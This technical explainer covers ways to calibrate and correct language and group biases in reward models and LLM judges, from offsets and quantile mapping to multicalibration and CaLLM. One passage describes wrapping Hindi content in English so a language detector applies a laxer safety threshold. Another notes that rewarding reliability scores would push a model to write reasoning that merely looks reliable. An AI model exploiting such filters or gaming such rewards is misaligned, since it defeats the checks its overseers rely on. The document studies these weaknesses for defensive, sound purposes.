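
Suppose a reward model's scores average 2.0 in language A and 2.5 in language B. Matched translations show that it scores B 1.0 too high compared with A. Subtracting 1.0 from B's scores brings their average to 1.5, so A's answers are half a point better on average, although B's raw average was higher.

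Standardising subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Both means become 0, which erases the real half-point difference. The table shows the effect on a filter, assuming normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in both languages. The filter's threshold is 2.0 before standardising and 0 after.

| | Raw scores | Offset | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
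| Mean of B | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| A's answers accepted | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B's answers accepted | 69% | 31% | 50% |

Standardising lowers B's scores by only 0.5 relative to A's, when correcting the shift requires 1.0. If B's answers had been better, with a raw mean of 4.0, it would have lowered them by 2.0, because the adjustment depends on how good the answers in the pool are.

Standardising works much better when the means and standard deviations come from answers with the same mix of quality in every group, as in *XQ-MEval*. To put a B score s on A's scale, the developer then calculates

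m_A + (σ_A / σ_B) · (s − m_B),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation on the matched answers. If these are 1.8 and 1.0 for A, and 2.8 and 0.5 for B, a B score of 3.3 becomes 2.8. An offset alone would give 2.3, because it ignores B's narrower spread. But noise also contributes to the spread. If B's scores vary more only because the reward model is noisier in B, the formula squeezes B's real differences in quality together.

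Both corrections require the developer to know which group an answer belongs to. Zhou and colleagues found that an offset per language removed about 61% of the acceptance gap, but they also showed how someone could exploit it. They set a Skywork reward model's thresholds to accept half of the safety responses in each language, which put them at −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi. Then they wrapped Hindi content in English text. A language detector labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English, and the lower English threshold let 75% through instead of 50%. A developer could apply the strictest threshold whenever the language is uncertain, but this would reject more acceptable answers that mix languages.

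### Offsets from several judges

Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, estimate offsets by comparing judges with one another. Six judges scored the same work on 55 software tasks from 0 to 100, with prompts in eight languages. GPT-4o's average was 36 points above GPT-5.4's in English and 11 points below it in Spanish. From each judge's scores in each language, the correction subtracts

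(judge's mean in that language) − (judge's overall mean) − (language's mean over all judges) + (overall mean).

Suppose one judge averages 60 in English and 70 in Hindi, and another averages 50 in both. The formula gives −2.5 for the first judge in English and +2.5 in Hindi, and the opposite for the second. Subtracting these values changes the first judge's averages to 62.5 and 67.5, and the second's to 47.5 and 52.5. Both judges now score Hindi 5 points higher than English, which is the average of their original gaps of 10 and 0.

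The correction therefore makes the judges agree about each language, whether or not they are right. If both had overrated Hindi by 10 points, the correction would have changed nothing. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this and say that correcting a shift that the judges share would require an outside anchor, such as human labels. This limitation matters because the evaluators that Zhou and colleagues tested mostly favoured the same languages.

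The correction raised a five-judge panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6% on M-RewardBench preference pairs in seven languages, so the differences between judges were at least partly errors. But the method can also remove a real difference, for example if one judge understands Hindi better than the others.

### Quantile mapping and InfAlign

Quantile mapping replaces a score with its rank within its group, as a fraction between 0 and 1. An answer that outscores 80% of the Hindi answers gets 0.8. This corrects shifts, slopes and more complex distortions, but it assumes that quality has the same distribution in every group. A threshold of 0.7 accepts 30% of each group, regardless of quality. That suits a developer who wants to keep the same share of each language's answers, but not one who wants the best answers overall.

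Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, apply the same idea to individual prompts. They sample K responses to a prompt from the reference model and give a new response the value

C(x, y) = (number scoring lower + half the number that tie) / K.

With K = 100, a response that beats 83 samples and ties with 2 gets 0.84, which means that it beats about 84% of the reference model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers call this reward calibration, but the score is not the probability that the response is correct.

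C is a good reward for optimisation within prompts. It stays the same under any change to a prompt's scores that keeps their order, so it removes both prompt offsets and differences in scale. The average of C over a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference model, as judged by the reward model, so training on C optimises that win rate directly.

C is only an estimate, because K is finite. With probability 1 − δ, the error for every possible response to a prompt is at most

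√(ln(2/δ) / (2K)).

For K = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14, and halving it takes 400 samples.

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 models on two dialogue tasks and a summarisation task. For a given distance from the reference model, training on C gave higher win rates than the other methods on dialogue and about the same on summaries. For models that would later use best-of-4, they trained on e^(10·C), which gives the most weight to the top responses. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpful dialogue and up to 8% on summaries. They judged wins using a larger reward model, which agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time.

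C would be a poor score for pooled selection because the reference model's answers to every prompt get scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, unless many responses tie. If all 100 answers to a hard problem are wrong and all 100 answers to an easy one are right, a threshold of 0.7 would keep about 30 wrong answers and reject about 70 right ones. Subtracting prompt averages discards less information than C does, and even that made selection worse in the Poolwise experiments. C also keeps the order of the responses to a prompt, so it can't correct a bonus for one model's style.

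### A calibration curve for each group

With correctness labels, the developer no longer has to assume that quality is equal across groups. A common method is Platt scaling, fitted separately in each group g:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a_g + b_g · s.

The estimated probability p then replaces the score s, and one threshold on p applies to every group. The two constants can correct for a shift and a difference in slope, and a more flexible curve can fit other shapes if there are enough labels.

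Even with perfect data, a calibration curve and an offset from matched content give different results. In the earlier example, the offset makes equally good answers in A and B score the same on average. But B's answers are worse on average. By Sočan's formula, if the reliability of the corrected scores is 0.8, an answer with a corrected score of 3 has an expected quality of

0.2 · 2.0 + 0.8 · 3 = 2.8 in A, and 0.2 · 1.5 + 0.8 · 3 = 2.7 in B.

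A calibration curve accounts for this difference. A developer who wants to select the best answers should use the curve, while one who wants to treat equally good answers equally should apply only the offset.

Thresholds set using labels can vary widely between groups. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tests systems that act on an answer if their confidence is high enough and otherwise send the request to a person. With a threshold of 0.9, all three models acted on a smaller share of requests in each of 50 languages than in English. One of them, gpt-6-luna, acted on 72% of its correct answers in English and 51% in Swahili, but its calibration error did not reveal this gap. On a set of everyday requests, the threshold at which at most 5% of the answers acted on were wrong was 0.52 in English, but ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages. Some of that range may be due to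 chance, since the researchers calculated the thresholds and the error rates from the same requests.

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) selects a scoring model separately for each translation direction, such as English to Hindi, and converts that model's scores into a threshold for the direction. Raw scores then don't need to be comparable across directions, but every direction needs its own benchmark data.

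If the mix of answers later changes, a calibration curve needs importance weighting or new labels.

### What multicalibration requires

Most candidates belong to several groups, and correcting one group at a time can count the same error twice. Suppose a reward model scores Hindi answers 1.0 too high and has no bias toward chat, but 80% of the chat answers are in Hindi. Chat answers then appear to score 0.8 too high on average. A developer who subtracts both the Hindi and chat offsets lowers Hindi chat scores by 1.8 instead of 1.0, and lowers English chat scores by 0.8 when they needed no correction.

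Fitting all the group offsets together in one regression avoids this. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes such a method for predicted probabilities. It makes the average error zero in every group, but a group's scores can still be too high at the top of the scale and too low at the bottom.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, also rules out these errors. If f(x) is the predicted probability that candidate x is correct, and Y is 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for an incorrect one, the condition is

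E[Y − f(x) | f(x) = p, x in g] = 0 for every group g and every score p.

In other words, among the candidates in a group that score 0.7, 70% must be correct, and this must hold for every group and score, including groups that overlap. Real predictions never achieve this exactly, so Detommaso and colleagues allow a small error α. Every group must satisfy

(group's share of the data) · (average squared gap between score and share correct) < α.

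The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With α = 0.001, the root-mean-square gap can reach 0.04 in a group that makes up half of the data, but 0.32 in a group that makes up 1%.

### Finding and patching the worst errors

The standard algorithm corrects one combination of group and score at a time:

1. Round the scores to a grid, such as multiples of 0.01.
2. For every combination, subtract the score from the share of candidates that are correct. This is the gap.
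3. Choose the combination with the largest value of (share of the data) · gap².
4. Add the gap to the scores of all its candidates, and round again.
5. Repeat until every group meets the limit.

Apart from rounding, each patch lowers the average squared error of the predictions by the value in step 3. Detommaso and colleagues give an upper limit of 4/α² on the number of patches.

Suppose a verifier scores 400 answers, 100 from each combination of two languages and two subjects. It gives every answer 0.6, and 60% are correct, so a single calibration curve would leave the scores unchanged. The developer sets α to 0.01 and lists four groups: English, Hindi, mathematics and chat.

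| Answers | Correct | Original score | After the first patch | After the second patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English mathematics | 90% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| English chat | 70% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hindi mathematics | 50% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Hindi chat | 30% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

At first, 80% of the English answers and 40% of the Hindi ones are correct, so each language has a value of 0.5 · 0.2² = 0.02. Mathematics and chat each have a value of 0.005. If the algorithm breaks the tie by patching Hindi, the Hindi scores fall to 0.4.

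The English answers still have a value of 0.02. The only mathematics answers that still score 0.6 are the English ones, and 90% of those are correct. Their value is 0.25 · 0.3² = 0.0225, which is larger than the English answers' 0.02, so the algorithm patches them next. English mathematics was not a listed group, but the algorithm could isolate it because the first patch gave the Hindi answers a different score.

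The largest remaining error is 0.005, for chat, so the algorithm stops. With a smaller α, it would continue until each combination's score matched its share correct. The two patches reduced the average squared gap across the four combinations from 0.05 to 0.0075.

A threshold of 0.5 would now accept all the English answers and reject all the Hindi ones, including 80 that are correct. Like simpler forms of calibration, multicalibration doesn't give correct answers in every group an equal chance of acceptance.

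If there are too many possible groups to list, the developer can search for those with systematic errors by training a model to predict the errors, Y − f(x), from features of the candidates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this search works if the model can find even weak patterns in the errors.

The algorithm can also overfit. If a combination has only 10 answers and 8 are correct, the standard error of that 80% is about 13 percentage points, so the patch will partly fit noise. To reduce this, Detommaso and colleagues patch all the answers in a group that score at or below a given value, or at or above it, instead of only those with exactly that score. These larger sets give more stable estimates, and perfect multicalibration still means the same thing if the share correct changes smoothly with the score.

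### CaLLM, multicalibration for pairwise judges

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, applies multicalibration to judges that compare two answers. The main judge, Muse-Glimmer-30B, outputs a confidence that people would prefer the first answer. CaLLM adjusts this confidence using human preference labels and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ. The researchers tested it on five datasets of 709 to 73,900 comparisons each, and never used the same prompt for both fitting and testing.

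They represent each bias by several groups. Length (verbosity), for example, has separate groups for pairs in which one answer is shorter than, as long as, or longer than the other. The error for a bias is the largest calibration error among its groups. The table shows the median reduction across datasets.

| Bias | CaLLM | Best result from other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Position (which answer comes first) | about 64% | about 36% |
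| Verbosity | about 60% | about 22% |
| Family (answers from the judge's own model family) | about 46% | about 31% |

This comparison favours CaLLM, because some of the other methods use no human labels. One of them averages the judge's confidence over both orders of the answers. A fairer test compares CaLLM with methods that use the same labels to fit one correction for all the data, and CaLLM beat these in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

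CaLLM also raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points. On the largest dataset, accuracy rose by about 6 points, to 69%. A correction can improve accuracy when it moves a confidence across 0.5, which reverses the verdict. Suppose CaLLM changes a confidence from 0.45 to 0.60, and 0.60 is calibrated. The verdict's chance of being right then rises from 40% to 60%. If this happens in a tenth of comparisons, overall accuracy rises by 2 points.

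CaLLM can correct a bias that nobody has specified, as long as the numerical summary reflects the judge's errors. But adding explicit indicators for position, length and family reduced verbosity errors by a further 32% on average. Position errors also fell on all five datasets, by about a third on RewardBench. Family errors, which were already small on the larger datasets, changed little.

These results apply only to pairwise judgments, which can't be used to set a global threshold. The researchers leave scores for single answers to future work. Rare groups are harder to correct, especially in small datasets. After correction, the position error was 13.4% on the smallest dataset, compared with 2.8% on the largest.

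CaLLM also inherits the preferences of the people who provided the labels. If they choose longer answers more often than the content justifies, CaLLM will learn to do the same.

### Groups based on reasoning traces

Other multicalibrated predictors do score single answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, October 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that an answer is correct. The method groups answers by topic and by features of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. Another language model labels these features by answering questions such as whether the reasoning expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim.

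Errors within a topic can cancel out. After calibration by topic, one set of answers about computer security had an average predicted probability of 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. The average predictions for the two subsets were almost the same. The subsets are small, so the percentages are uncertain, but the difference is large.

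The researchers tested the method on Qwen3-8B's answers to four sets of questions. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted probabilities on held-out answers.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One curve for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic groups | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
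| Reasoning groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

A single curve accounts for most of the improvement on every dataset, so developers should try it before anything more complicated. Adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the error by a further 4.5–15.0%. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the benefit came mainly from better predictions for individual answers, not from making scores more comparable across topics.

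Reasoning groups alone improved calibration within topics compared with a single curve, even though the method used no topic labels. This is probably because the same signs of a possible error appear in many topics. In all six topics the researchers illustrate, at initial confidences of 90% to 100%, the single curve overestimated accuracy when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and underestimated it otherwise.

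The method requires access to the reasoning and to correctness labels for a representative set of questions. The predictors worked best on the dataset used to fit them, although those with reasoning groups transferred fairly well to other datasets. Fedorova and colleagues don't use the probabilities to train the language model. A developer who used them as a reward would give the model an incentive to write reasoning that looks reliable.

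### Retraining the evaluator

Retraining can reduce a mismatch without requiring the developer to identify the group of each new answer, which is one reason Zhou and colleagues prefer it to corrections after scoring. But the training data must contain information about the mismatch. Zhu and colleagues supplied this information for an overrated model by relabelling preference pairs with an offset. To correct a shift between languages, the developer needs absolute ratings or comparisons between prompts.

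A retrained model has a new scale and may have new biases. The developer should therefore reset any threshold and repeat the tests for every group, including those that had no mismatch in the old model.

### Choosing a correction

The table suggests a starting point for common decisions.

| Decision | With matched content but no labels | With correctness labels in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on one model's answers | No correction for a prompt or language shift | The same |
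| Keep the answers most likely to be correct | Offset, as an approximation | Calibration curves, or multicalibration if groups overlap |
| Treat equally good answers equally | Offset, plus a slope if the content covers several quality levels | Thresholds that accept the same share of correct answers in each group |
| Keep a fixed share of every group | Quantile mapping | Quantile mapping |
| Compare groups' average quality | Offset and slope | Averages of the labels, or of calibrated scores |

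If the developer has neither matched content nor labels, standardising the scores would make them look comparable only by assuming that the groups are equally good. Labelling a small random sample from each group is a better use of time.

The number of labels limits how detailed the correction can be. With 100 labels in a group, the standard error of the constant in Platt scaling is at least 0.2 in log-odds, which is about 5 percentage points when half the answers are correct. For smaller groups, the developer can fit one slope for all groups and a separate constant for each.

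Estimates for small groups also improve if they borrow information from larger ones. Instead of using a group's estimated offset directly, the developer uses

w · (group's offset) + (1 − w) · (average offset), with w = V / (V + s²/n),

where V is the variance of the true offsets between groups, s is the standard deviation of the score differences on matched answers, and n is the number of those answers. Suppose V is 0.25, s is 2 and the average offset is 0.2. A language with an estimated offset of 1.0 from 16 answers has a w of 0.5 and gets an offset of 0.6. With 100 answers, w would be 0.86 and the offset 0.89. This reduces errors on average, but it can undercorrect a language whose offset really is unusual.

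The developer should then test the correction on prompts not used to fit it, keeping all responses to a prompt and all its translations in the same set. If the developer uses the test prompts to choose between several corrections, the final estimate needs a third set of prompts, because the best correction's result on the test prompts will be partly due to luck.

The test should measure the quality of the accepted answers as well as the gap between groups. In the example with languages A and B, standardising makes the acceptance rates exactly equal, but it accepts more of B's weaker answers than the offset does. A developer who checked only the acceptance rates would wrongly choose standardising.
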